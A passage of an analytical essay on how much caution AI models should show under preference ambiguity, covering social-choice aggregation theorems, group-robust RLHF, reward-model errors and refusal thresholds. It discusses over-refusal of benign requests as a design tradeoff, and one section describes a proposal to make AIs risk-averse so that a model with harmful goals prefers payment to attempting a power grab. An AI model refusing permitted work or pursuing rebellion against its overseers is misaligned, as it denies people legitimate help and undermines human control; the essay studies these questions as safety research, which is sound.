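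Thoma assumes that the probabilities are known and the cases are independent. Preference ambiguity can make both assumptions false. Stefánsson illustrates ambiguity with two coins, one known to be fair and the other known to have either two heads or two tails. A single $10 bet on heads might seem to have an even chance of winning with either coin. But a hundred such bets on the fair coin will almost certainly pay between $350 and $650 in total, while a hundred on the other coin will pay either nothing or $1,000. Repetition does not reduce the uncertainty about the second coin, because every toss depends on the same unknown fact.

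A developer who does not know what share of people ask a question for a benign reason is in a similar position. Suppose a model must either answer every request about cleaning products in full or always give the partial answer. The table shows the chance that full answers earn a lower total than partial answers. In the middle column, each request independently has an 80% chance of being benign. In the last column, the true share is the same for all users and is again either 50% or 90%, with weights of one quarter and three quarters.

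| Number of requests | Known share of 80% | Unknown share of 50% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 3% | 16% |
| 100 | about 0.0001% | 24% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 25% |

For a single request, the two situations are equally risky. Over many requests, the chance of doing worse almost disappears if the share is known, but it approaches 25% if the share is unknown, which is the weight on the 50% figure. The variance of the average score for n full answers shows why:

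- known share: 40.96/n
- unknown share: 33.28/n + 7.68

As the number of users n grows, the differences between individual users average out, but the 7.68 remains because it comes from doubt about the population they all belong to. Errors in a reward model don't average out either. If the reward model wrongly scores long answers as better, the trained model will tend to write long answers for everyone, so adding users only repeats the mistake.

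This does not refute neutrality, because full answers still have the higher expected value. Over 10,000 requests, they have a three-in-four chance of earning 30,000 points more than partial answers and a one-in-four chance of earning 10,000 fewer. But the developer is in effect making one very large bet, without the near-certainty that made neutrality so attractive in Thoma's example.

The developer therefore has less reason for caution than a single user when risks are independent, but may have more when ambiguity is shared, because a mistake that harms each user slightly could affect all of them. Unlike a single user, the developer can also follow up the first hundred requests, which would almost certainly reveal whether the benign share was 50% or 90%, and then change the policy. The case for lasting caution is strongest where harm is hard to observe or impossible to undo.

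### Caution about the AI's own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AIs cautious about their own resources instead, by training them to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power they control less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to protect people if an AI turns out to have harmful goals, because the AI could still prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

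The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its aversion to risk. Suppose that α is 0.01 and the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success. If it believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, however much it could gain by rebelling. The exponential also appears in multiplier preferences, but there it is applied to the value of an answer when the developer doubts what people want. Here it is applied to the AI's own wealth, and the probabilities are the AI's own estimates.

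Forethought notes that an AI that is risk-averse about its own money could still be paid in a way that makes it risk-neutral about its user's money, much as hedge funds pay cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. Such an AI could also answer ambiguous requests in full. But Forethought acknowledges that rewarding risk aversion in training might produce an AI that is timid in general, and recommends experiments to test this.

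### Do raters' attitudes enter the model unnoticed?

A developer who trains for neutrality may still get a cautious model if the raters were cautious when they compared the answers. Suppose raters judge the full and partial answers about cleaning products without knowing who asked, and believe the chance of a benign request is between 50% and 90%. Raters who judge by the worst case put the partial answer 1 point ahead, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose it 73% of the time. Neutral raters who estimate the chance at 80% would choose the full answer 88% of the time.

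A reward model trained on the cautious raters' choices would learn that the partial answer is one point better. The data would not reveal that this gap came from caution, because neutral raters would make the same choices if they thought only half of such requests were benign, or if they accepted the 80% estimate but valued a full answer to a harmful request at −21 instead of −6. A developer who mistook the raters' caution for a judgement about quality might then add a pessimistic objective and count the same doubt twice. The model would also stay cautious after the developer had confirmed the 80% estimate, unless raters judged the answers again with that information.

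Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk. If a cautious investor rates every decision an AI makes, the AI may learn to make only safe investments, even though taking some risks would leave the investor with more money at retirement. This mechanism is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows that training examples can change an attitude nobody set out to train, but it did not use raters' comparisons.

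A developer could test for the effect by telling one group of raters that 80% of the people who send a certain request have a benign purpose, and telling another group only that the share is between 70% and 90%. If the second group chose the partial answer more often, ambiguity aversion would be a likely reason, although some raters might have assumed a figure below 80%.

If a developer instructs raters to prefer the safer answer when in doubt, the labels reflect the developer's attitude to ambiguity, even if they look like the public's preferences. Without that instruction, the labels would probably mix several attitudes, since people differ widely in how they respond to ambiguity. The trained model's caution would then depend on who did the rating, and might not match any rater's attitude.

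## Can many people's attitudes be combined into one?

If no single party should decide how cautious a model is, a developer might try to combine everybody's attitudes. The economist John Harsanyi published the classic theorem on combining preferences in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everybody does (the Pareto principle). He showed that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

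This result fails when people are ambiguity-averse. Suppose Maya and Tom share an assistant, and its developer can release one of two updates. Update X will be very useful to one of them, but nobody knows which. Update Y will help both a little.

| Update | Maya | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, if it suits Maya | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X, if it suits Tom | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Y, in either case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

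If Maya and Tom both judge by the worst case and can't rule out either outcome, each values X at 0 and Y at 0.5, so both prefer Y. But X has twice the total of Y whichever outcome occurs, so the developer can't both respect their unanimous preference and choose by total welfare in each outcome. The total involves no ambiguity because Maya's and Tom's doubts cancel out in the sum. If they agreed that the winner would pay the loser 1 point, both would prefer X, but users of a language model can rarely share the benefit of an answer in this way.

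### What the impossibility theorem requires

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove that this conflict is general. Their theorem concerns an event E, such as "the update suits Maya", and has three conditions:

1. Every person's preferences, and society's, are complete, transitive and continuous.
2. Everyone, including society, has a set of "regular" acts. Mixtures of regular acts are also regular, and regular acts are useless as a hedge: mixing one into two acts never changes how those acts rank. This applies to acts that yield one regular act if E happens and another if it doesn't. A weak form of the sure-thing principle also holds for such acts. Under maxmin, the constant acts are regular.
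3. Tastes differ enough. For each person there are two acts, regular for everyone and for society, between which only that person has a strict preference.

A number k represents a person's attitude to ambiguity. If a prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0, k is the value of a bet on event E plus the value of a bet against it, minus 1. A neutral person has a k of zero. A maxmin agent who thinks E has a 50% to 90% chance values the two bets at 0.5 and 0.1, so k is −0.4. The Dutch adults whose average figures for a large stock market gain and its opposite added up to 88% had a k of about −0.12.

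By the theorem, society respects every unanimous strict preference exactly when two conditions hold. First, on acts that depend only on E, society's value must be a weighted sum of individual values, plus a constant. Second, if two or more people have positive weight, k must be zero for all of them. An ambiguity-averse person therefore either has zero weight or is the only person with positive weight.

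The example of Maya and Tom shows why. If they have equal weights, society is indifferent between "2 for Maya" and "2 for Tom", so it should also be indifferent between either of these and X, which is certain to deliver one of them. That makes X as good as a sure total of 2, but the weighted sum of Maya's and Tom's own values for X is 0. Unequal weights don't help, because mixing acts produces another pair that society is indifferent between but Maya and Tom disagree about.

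Economists already knew that expected utility maximisers' preferences can be combined when everyone has the same beliefs, but not when beliefs and tastes both differ. Gajdos and colleagues show that maxmin agents' preferences can't be combined even when everyone has the same set of probabilities. They also construct an example in which the smooth ambiguity model fails in the same way, but they only conjecture that their result extends to that model in general.

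### When everybody wants the same outcomes

The theorem doesn't apply if people agree about outcomes and differ only in their beliefs or caution. Gajdos and colleagues show that a weighted sum can then combine their values. Suppose everyone accepts the original values in the cleaning-product example. A neutral person who puts the chance of a benign request at 80% values the full answer at 6.8 and the partial answer at 4.8. A maxmin person with a range of 50% to 90% values them at 2 and 3. With equal weights, the full answer scores 4.4 and the partial answer 3.9. The partial answer wins only if the cautious people have more than two thirds of the weight.

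This is Ellsberg's compromise between the best estimate and the worst case, except that his ρ is now the neutral people's share of the weight instead of one person's confidence. So attitudes can be averaged, but only among people who would agree on the right answer if they knew the facts.

When tastes differ, a planner can still add up people's own valuations. For Maya and Tom, these sum to 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the planner picks Y even though X gives a higher total in every state. A planner who judged each option by the lowest valuation anyone gives it would also respect unanimity and pick Y, but Gajdos and colleagues say it is unclear which other principles of rational choice that rule satisfies.

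### Combining tastes and beliefs but not attitudes

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) avoid the impossibility by requiring society to respect only unambiguous preferences, where the preferred option has at least as high an expected utility under every probability distribution the person considers plausible. Maya's preference for Y doesn't qualify, because she would prefer X if its chance of suiting her were above 25%. The same is true of Tom, so the planner can choose X.

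If society respects all unanimous preferences of this kind, and tastes are diverse, its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. It may use only the probability distributions that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible. In one example, the French government estimates a 10% to 50% chance of 4°C of warming under a climate policy, and the British government estimates 40% to 60%. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the ranges didn't overlap, it would have to give one of the governments no weight.

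A weaker principle avoids this by respecting unanimous preferences only when everyone has the same tastes about the possible outcomes. Society may then use any weighted average of the probability distributions that individuals consider plausible, which in this example allows any probability from 10% to 60%.

The choice between these principles can change what a model does. Suppose one group puts the chance that a request is benign at 50% to 90%, and another puts it at 70% to 95%. A maxmin model that uses only the shared range, 70% to 90%, answers in full. A maxmin model that pools the ranges has to consider 50%, so it gives the partial answer.

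Neither principle determines how cautious society should be. Danan and colleagues combine people's tastes and beliefs but leave the attitude to ambiguity to the planner, who completes the ranking with an α-maxmin rule whose α may vary from act to act. Individuals' own values of α play no part in the theorems.

Alon and Gayer do something similar in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016). Their individuals maximise expected utility but disagree about the probabilities, while society uses maxmin. They show that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when social utility is a weighted average of individual utilities and society's set of priors contains only weighted averages of individual beliefs. A planner who meets these conditions can be cautious because people disagree, but can't add further ambiguity. If everyone accepted the 80% estimate, the model would have to be ambiguity-neutral.

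### Combining advisers who are themselves cautious

A developer may also want to combine advisers who share its goals but are unsure of the facts. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, assume that all the experts have the decision-maker's utility function and that each applies maxmin to a set of probabilities. If Jᵢ(f) is expert i's value for act f, the decision-maker uses

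J(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σ λᵢ Jᵢ(f)

Here λ is a list of weights on the experts, and Λ is the set of lists that the decision-maker considers reasonable. If Λ has one member, the decision-maker takes a fixed weighted average of the experts' cautious values. If Λ contains every possible list, the decision-maker uses the most pessimistic expert's value.

Between these extremes, the rule can account for how many experts hold a view. Suppose nine experts give a good outcome a 40% chance and one gives it 10%. If the rule considers every probability from 10% to 40%, the worst case is 10%, and it would still be 10% if nine experts said 10% and one said 40%. If the lone expert's weight must instead be between 5% and 20%, with the others sharing the rest, the worst case is 34% when the nine experts say 40% and 11.5% when they say 10%.

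Crès and colleagues also give a reason to distrust relying on the overlap between experts' probability ranges. In their example, one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the opposite. The only probability both accept is 50%, so a planner who uses the overlap becomes certain of that figure even though both experts are uncertain. Danan and colleagues partly answer this objection, since ranges can differ because experts have separate but compatible evidence that rules out different probabilities. A developer should therefore find out why the ranges differ before discarding the parts that don't overlap.

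### Agreement for opposite reasons

All of these results depend on how much respect unanimity deserves. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle treats agreement the same way whether people share their reasons or have conflicting ones. For example, two enemies may both want a duel because each is sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight.

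Maya and Tom have the same set of probabilities, but their preference for Y has a similar flaw. Maya judges X as if it will suit Tom, and Tom judges it as if it will suit Maya. If they both used the same single probability, anywhere between 25% and 75%, both would prefer X. This weakens the case for honouring their choice of Y but doesn't remove it, because each of them could in fact get nothing.

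Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find the same problem in shared hesitation. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think a certain state has a 20% to 80% chance of occurring. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and Bob the reverse. At 80%, the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she won't say the status quo is at least as good. At 20%, it is worth 10 to Bob, so he won't either. If society had to share their hesitation, it could not favour the status quo, even though the reform loses 40 points in total whichever state occurs. They prove that, when tastes are diverse, society can respect such hesitation only by following one person's tastes, unless everyone whose preferences count holds the same single probability. They recommend respecting it only where tastes don't conflict. The planner must then consider every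 combination of individual beliefs, and can't pick a convenient probability from the permitted range.

People can also agree because each lacks information the other has. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this complementary ignorance. One rater might know that a user has bleach, and another that the user has ammonia. Both might approve an answer that either would reject after talking to the other.

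Preference data are vulnerable to all these problems because a comparison records which response a rater chose but not why. Two raters may prefer the same refusal, one because the user seems dangerous and the other because the alternative answer is inaccurate. They would disagree if that answer were corrected, but the reward model learns only that both preferred the refusal.

### Training for the worst-served group

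Training one reward model on everyone's labels already combines their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the trained policy follows an implicit aggregation rule, and that it doesn't optimise society's preferences if the raters are unrepresentative contractors. Some methods make the rule explicit by optimising for the group the model serves worst.

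MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation. It then trains one policy to maximise the lowest of their expected rewards. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea to DPO. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of group relative policy optimization, the unrelated algorithm on which DRRO builds.) The policy minimises

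max over w of Σ w_g × (DPO loss on group g's comparisons)

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. Training alternates between two steps. It raises the weight of groups with high losses, and then updates the policy with those weights. A correction for group size keeps a small group from being overlooked because its comparisons come up less often.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinion data from groups around the world. It significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps in loss between groups. They concede that the objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise with ordinary training.

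Their method adds a description of the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, which is much easier than finding one answer for everybody. A sufficiently flexible model could in principle serve every group as well as a model trained for that group alone. The group weights would then mostly determine how much of the training is focused on each group.

A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it as well as possible. The lowest possible average loss is 0.69 for a group whose members split evenly on every pair, but 0.20 for one whose members agree 95% of the time. The method may therefore concentrate on the most divided group, even though no change to the model would serve it better. Measuring how far each group's loss is above its minimum would avoid this, much as regret compares an option with the best one available.

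Later work has focused on small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when some groups supply much less data than others. Its method learns traits that groups share, so data from large groups also improve the reward estimates for small ones, and it provably outperforms MaxMin-RLHF.

TPO, which did better than DPO for the worst-served group, limits how far the group weights can move from their shares in the training data. If two groups supply 70% and 30% of the comparisons and the limit is 0.1, the smaller group's weight can rise to at most 40%. Jian and Yang also prove that, as the sample grows, the learned policy approaches the one that unlimited data would give, but the guaranteed rate depends on the size of the smallest group, so adding data from the majority does not improve it.

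### Fairness or ignorance?

Group-robust training uses the same mathematics as pessimism about an uncertain reward. Both can be written as

maximise over π: min over w in W of Σ w_k E_π[r_k]

The rule for combining experts has this form too. What the minimum means depends on what k stands for.

| What k stands for | What the weights mean | What could make the worst case unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
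| Groups that want different things | How much priority each group gets | Giving each group its own answer |
| Groups whose future numbers are unknown | Each group's share of users | Counting the users |
| Competing hypotheses about what everybody wants | How likely each hypothesis is | Collecting more ratings |

Taking the minimum is a judgment about fairness in the first row, where each reward function is correct for a different group, and a judgment about how to handle ignorance in the third row, where only one reward function is correct and we don't know which.

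Suppose a long answer is worth 3 to people who like long answers and 0 to people who like short ones. A short answer is worth the reverse, and a medium one is worth 2 to both. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum value selects the medium one, whether 90% of users like long answers or the developer is 90% sure that all of them do.

If 90% of users like long answers, choosing medium ones gives those users 1 point less and the other 10% 2 points more. A thousand more ratings would only confirm the split, but a length setting could give everyone 3 points. If the developer is instead 90% sure that all users like long answers, choosing medium ones protects every user in case the developer is wrong. More ratings would show which length they all prefer, and then everyone could have 3 points without a setting.

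Ambiguity aversion and concern for the worst-off person can also lead to the same choice. Somebody who cares about the worst-off person might choose Y for Maya and Tom even if X were known to have an even chance of suiting either of them, because X always leaves one of them with nothing. Maya and Tom would both switch to X if they learned those odds. A developer could use this difference as a test, because a preference for Y that remains when the odds are known isn't ambiguity aversion.

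Training methods often don't separate uncertainty about preferences from disagreement between people. Ramesh and colleagues aim for equitable performance across groups, while Jian and Yang use group weights to prepare for a change in who the users are. Jian and Yang allow separately for changes in preferences, but that allowance covers both noisy labels and lasting differences of opinion within a group. If 30% of a group's labels are errors, the model should learn to disregard them, but if 30% of the group's members want something else, the model should try to serve them.

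Penalising uncertainty while also prioritising the worst-off group can produce odd results. A small group usually has the most uncertain reward estimate. If a developer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each group's estimated reward and then trains the model to raise the lowest result, a small group may get priority merely because few of its members were asked. It would then lose that priority once more data arrived, even if the model served its members no better.

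### What averaging does to diverse preferences

Even a developer who cares only about users' average satisfaction, not fairness or caution, can't rely on pooled votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always learns a policy with the highest achievable average utility.

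They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(γ[u(x) − u(y)]). The larger γ is, the more decisive the choices are. Even with unlimited users, if each makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(γ/2) × (1 + exp(−γ)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

This is about 2.5 when γ is 5 and about 5 when γ is 10, and it falls to 1 as γ approaches zero. Decisive choices reveal less about the strength of a preference, because an option with a modest advantage wins nearly as often as one with a large advantage.

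A majority with a weak preference can therefore outvote a minority with a much stronger one. Suppose γ is 10, 70% of users value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, and the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. A gets 51% of the votes, so standard training ranks it first, although B's average utility is more than four times as high.

Methods differ in how much worse than this limit they can be. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head votes against its strongest rival. This also involves a minimum, but it is taken over rival answers and expresses neither fairness nor ignorance. The method's distortion matches the lower limit for any population, any way of choosing the pairs and any cap on KL divergence from the reference policy.

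Without a KL limit tying the policy to the reference, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about γ. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in γ. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, no bound based on γ holds. The KL limit makes the policy depend on the sizes of the fitted rewards, which pooled votes can skew, rather than only on which answer ranks first.

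These are worst cases, and they don't show how much satisfaction real models lose. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up co-written by Haghtalab with a title that describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", which suggests a milder verdict. Average utility is only one standard, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead examines how the losses arise across participants and groups.

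The lower limit also shows that disagreement can create ignorance. Anonymous votes don't reveal which side cares more, so a developer who wants only the best average still faces preference ambiguity. Several comparisons from each person could reduce this ambiguity, but only if the training method keeps track of who made them. RLHF and Nash learning pool the votes, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower limit applies to both, however many comparisons each user provides.

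## How could the level of caution be chosen and checked?

Once a developer has decided whose attitude to follow, they still need a number to put into the system. Most of the settings described so far combine how much the data leave unknown, which the developer can estimate, with how averse to be to that uncertainty, which somebody has to decide. Setting the two separately lets the system become less cautious as the data improve.

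### Estimating a range from data

In the cleaning-product example, the developer doesn't know what share of such requests are benign. By following up a sample, the developer can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true share about 95% of the time. The table uses Wilson's formula, a standard one for shares, to calculate the interval, which serves as the maxmin model's ambiguity set.

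| Requests followed up | Benign | 95% interval | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | Partial answer |
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% | Full answer |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | Full answer |

The full answer is best when a request has more than a 60% chance of being benign, so 25 follow-ups are enough. A 99% interval would require about 40. Choosing the confidence level is itself a decision about caution, because the data don't determine it.

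The interval covers only sampling error. People with harmful purposes may lie in a follow-up or not reply, and the mix of users can change once attackers learn which wording works.

### Choosing θ by what the data could detect

The adversary in multiplier preferences replaces the reference belief with a worst-case distribution. Hansen and Sargent constrain the choice of θ by asking how easily a statistician could tell the two apart. Given a sample, the statistician picks whichever distribution makes that sample more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of how often the statistician picks the worst case when the reference belief is true and how often they pick the reference belief when the worst case is true. It is 50% if the distributions are identical and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart.

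A very low detection-error probability means the data would probably have exposed the worst case already, so guarding against it is excessive. The developer can lower θ until this probability falls to a chosen level. The table shows the result for the full answer, with an 80% reference belief and a chosen level of 10%.

| Requests followed up | Worst-case chance of a benign request | θ | Choice |
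|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 10 | Partial answer |
| 100 | 69% | 27 | Full answer |
| 1,000 | 77% | 81 | Full answer |

The developer's attitude is the same in every row, and θ rises only because the evidence improves. A detection-error probability is easier to reuse across reward models than θ is, because the θ it implies also rises in proportion to the utilities.

*Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection theory in the same way to calibrate ambiguity aversion, including in a model related to the smooth ambiguity model. QuantEcon's lecture on asset prices, *Doubts or Variability?*, shows why such a check is useful. It reports that modest doubt about a model can affect choices as much as very large risk aversion, so a setting that seems extreme when interpreted as risk aversion may seem reasonable when interpreted as doubt. But the test relies on past data, which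 can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet, so a developer who expects one needs a wider range than the test would give.

### Measuring errors in the reward model

Hahami and colleagues suspect that developers who tune the variance penalty by trial and error are partly correcting for badly measured uncertainty. If an ensemble's scores have half the standard deviation they should, their variance is a quarter of the correct value, and the developer has to make the penalty four times as strong to get the intended effect. The stronger penalty looks more cautious than it is, because it only makes up for the measurement error.

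Hahami and colleagues favour the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability, for training on raters' degrees of confidence. Gans (2026) shows in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that, under certain assumptions about the cost of learning, the logarithmic loss yields more informative predictions than the Brier score. Standard reward models already use a logarithmic loss, so keeping raters' degrees of confidence in the training data probably matters more than changing the loss. A developer can test the result by collecting new ratings for some pairs of answers and checking how often the revised reward gaps fall inside the predicted ranges.

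Wang and colleagues measure part of the error budget for DRRO, their regret-based training method. They have the starting model write several answers to each of a small set of pilot prompts, and score the answers with both the training reward model and a stronger evaluator. The total difference between the scores on a prompt gives a first guess for the base budget, δ₀. During training the budget is

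δ = δ₀ + α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The justification is an inequality that holds for any λ above zero:

average reward error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref exp(λ · error)]

The last term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant as the trained policy moves away from the reference. α takes the place of 1/λ. The inequality gives an upper limit on the error but does not show how fast the error grows. Wang and colleagues tune α on validation prompts that the stronger evaluator scores, rather than estimating it.

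The tuned KL term may well make up most of the budget. The default base budget is 2.5 points per sampled answer, or 40 for a group of 16, and the best version used an α of 10. If that version kept the default base, the KL term exceeded it once the divergence passed 4, and the policy scored best at a divergence of about 32. A developer could instead repeat the pilot measurement at several points in training and fit α to the errors found. Neither method would detect errors that the reward model and the evaluator share.

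### Finding out how much people mind

Estimating a person's attitude to ambiguity starts with their matching probability, the known chance they consider as good as an unknown one. Suppose someone is told that between 50% and 90% of a certain kind of request are benign, and considers this as good as a known 60%. That matching probability corresponds to an α of 0.75 in the α-maxmin rule, and with the values in the running example, it makes the person indifferent between the full and partial answers. Someone whose matching probability is 70% would want the full answer.

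Experimenters often measure attitudes with a price list, a series of choices in which one option gradually becomes more attractive. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known list for risk by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Each row offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize in either lottery rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later. A list for ambiguity would keep one option's odds unknown and raise the known odds of the other with each row.

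Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against calibrating an AI agent on hypothetical choices of this kind. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. Which of two people appears more cautious can also depend on how caution is measured. Preference data probably share the weakness of hypothetical choices, because a rater who compares two answers about toxic gas doesn't face the consequences of either.

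They have more confidence in a simple self-report. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, a question about general willingness to take risks predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. They therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five broad classes. For an international flight, a travel assistant would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone in the middle class three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. It could then adjust to the user's travel choices, without applying what it learns to their investments or health.

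Broad classes suit such noisy data because a precise estimate would mostly fit the noise. But the proposal is untested, and the evidence for self-report is mixed. Holt and Laury's review, cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, found little sign that choices in experiments explain the risks people say they take. In the German survey, a single underlying trait accounted for only about 60% of the variation in attitudes across areas of life. All of this evidence also concerns risk, so a separate question about unknown odds would need its own test.

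### Can training install a chosen attitude?

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target levels of β, their measure of risk aversion. The targets were 0.0001, which is close to neutral, and 0.0045. Before this training, the model's β was about 0.0091. For each pair of investments, they calculated the log odds that an agent with the target β would choose the first option, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its log odds closer to that value. They also penalised the model for favouring a position on the list and for changing its choice when a plainly worse third option was added.

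On pairs it had not seen in training, the model's β was 0.000087 for the lower target and 0.00456 for the higher one. These estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets, using the standard errors that Buchanan and Foster report, although they say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The differences are small in practice, at 13% and 1%, so the experiment shows that training can install a fairly precise attitude.

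The attitude may not extend to other kinds of questions, however, because the training and the tests used only one-letter choices between investments. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the question for the untrained model, its estimated β fell 60-fold, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. They did not report this test for the trained versions. Letting the untrained model reason first also changed its β, to 0.0050. A developer who trains a model to have such an attitude should therefore test it with different wording, with reasoning switched on, and on the requests the model will receive in use. The same method could target an ambiguity attitude if the questions gave ranges of probabilities, but that would be a new experiment.

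### In the weights or at the time of answering?

A developer can also leave the attitude to ambiguity out of the weights and apply it when the system chooses a response. Gans analyses this choice for a system that predicts whether a case is positive and then decides whether to act. If acting on a negative case loses c₁ points and failing to act on a positive one loses c₂, the system should act when the probability of a positive case is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). In the running example, a full answer to a harmful request is 6 points worse than a partial one, and a partial answer to a benign request is 4 points worse than a full one. The system should therefore answer fully when the probability that the request is benign is at least 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

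Developers can instead build these costs into training by giving one kind of error more weight and then using a fixed 50% threshold. With unlimited learning, both methods give the same decisions. But real training discourages extreme predictions, and heavier weights change which distinctions the model learns. If the model gives nearly the same score to requests with a 40% and an 80% chance of being benign, no later threshold can separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, weighted training produces less informative predictions, which are never better for a decision-maker who maximises expected utility. One of these conditions can fail for common choices of weights, so developers have to check it.

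Gans applies the same reasoning to RLHF, which builds one set of priorities into the model that writes the answers. RLHF improves the results if the reward is correct and priorities don't change. When priorities vary, a strongly optimised model does worse than a system that first learns the current priorities and then picks the best answer. That comparison favours the second system by assuming it can search every possible answer. If the starting model writes the best answer one time in 1,000, a sample of 16 answers has less than a 2% chance of containing it. Gans accepts that preferences are better built in during training when such a search is impractical. This can also be better when people have to interpret the probabilities themselves, as radiologists do with AI assessments, but software that applies a threshold doesn't have this difficulty.

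The argument has to change for ambiguity-averse systems, because they may plan to ask a useful question and then ignore the reply. To prevent this, a rule applied when the system answers must score "ask, then act on the reply" as a single option, and the system must follow through if the rule selects it.

One reasonable approach is to train the model to write good full answers, partial answers, refusals and questions, but keep the estimated probability, its range and the threshold outside the weights. The developer can then update the threshold without retraining the model. Any caution that must remain when others run the model with their own software should still be trained into the weights.

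### Higher stakes and mistakes that can be undone

A threshold based on the value of each outcome rises with the stakes, reaching 99% if a full answer to a harmful request is valued at −400. An ambiguity-averse system could require the lower end of its range of probability estimates, not just its best estimate, to clear the threshold.

Reversibility matters in two separate ways. A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one, and the value assigned to the harm should reflect this. The developer may also be able to discover a mistake and change the policy, which limits the losses from that mistake. Suppose again that the benign share is either 50% or 90%, and the developer tries full answers on 100 requests before following up. Compared with partial answers, the trial loses about 100 points if the share is 50% and gains about 300 if it is 90%. Prompt follow-up therefore makes a bolder policy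 reasonable where harm shows up quickly.

### Asking instead of guessing

A model that can ask about a request's purpose doesn't have to choose between boldness and caution immediately. Suppose it answers in full after a reassuring reply and in part after a worrying one. If there is an 80% chance that the request is benign, asking first is better than answering in full immediately as long as the replies identify the purpose correctly at least 73% of the time. Even at 95% accuracy, asking isn't worthwhile if the annoyance to users is more than about 1 point.

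Asking the question can be worthwhile even if many harmful users lie in reply. If 95% of benign users give a reassuring reply, asking is worthwhile until about 87% of harmful users do so too. If asking also makes the outcome half a point worse for every user, that limit falls to 45%.

There is little evidence on how well models ask clarifying questions. Gupta's study of over-compliance suggests that models ask too rarely, but it doesn't show whether their questions are good. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask a cautious traveller whether they would accept a longer layover for a smaller chance of delay, but did not test such questions. A useful test would include both requests that need a question and requests that don't. It would record whether the model asks, whether the user's answer changes its response, and whether the final result improves enough to justify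 asking.

### A worked example

To choose a setting, a developer needs held-out requests whose purpose is known, either because they were written for the test or because somebody followed them up. Users and people at risk should help set the values of the outcomes. With the values used here, giving a benign user a partial answer has a regret of 4 points, and refusing them has a regret of 13. For a harmful request, a full answer has a regret of 7 and a partial answer has a regret of 1.

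Suppose the suspicion scores of benign and harmful requests again follow bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart. The system converts the score into odds of harm, starting from an 80% benign share, and multiplies those odds by a caution setting. It answers in full if the adjusted chance of a benign request is above 60%, refuses if it is below 10%, and otherwise gives the partial answer. These are the results for four settings:

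| Caution setting | Harmful requests answered in full | Benign requests refused | Average regret, 80% benign | Highest average regret, 50% to 90% benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 12% | 0.4% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
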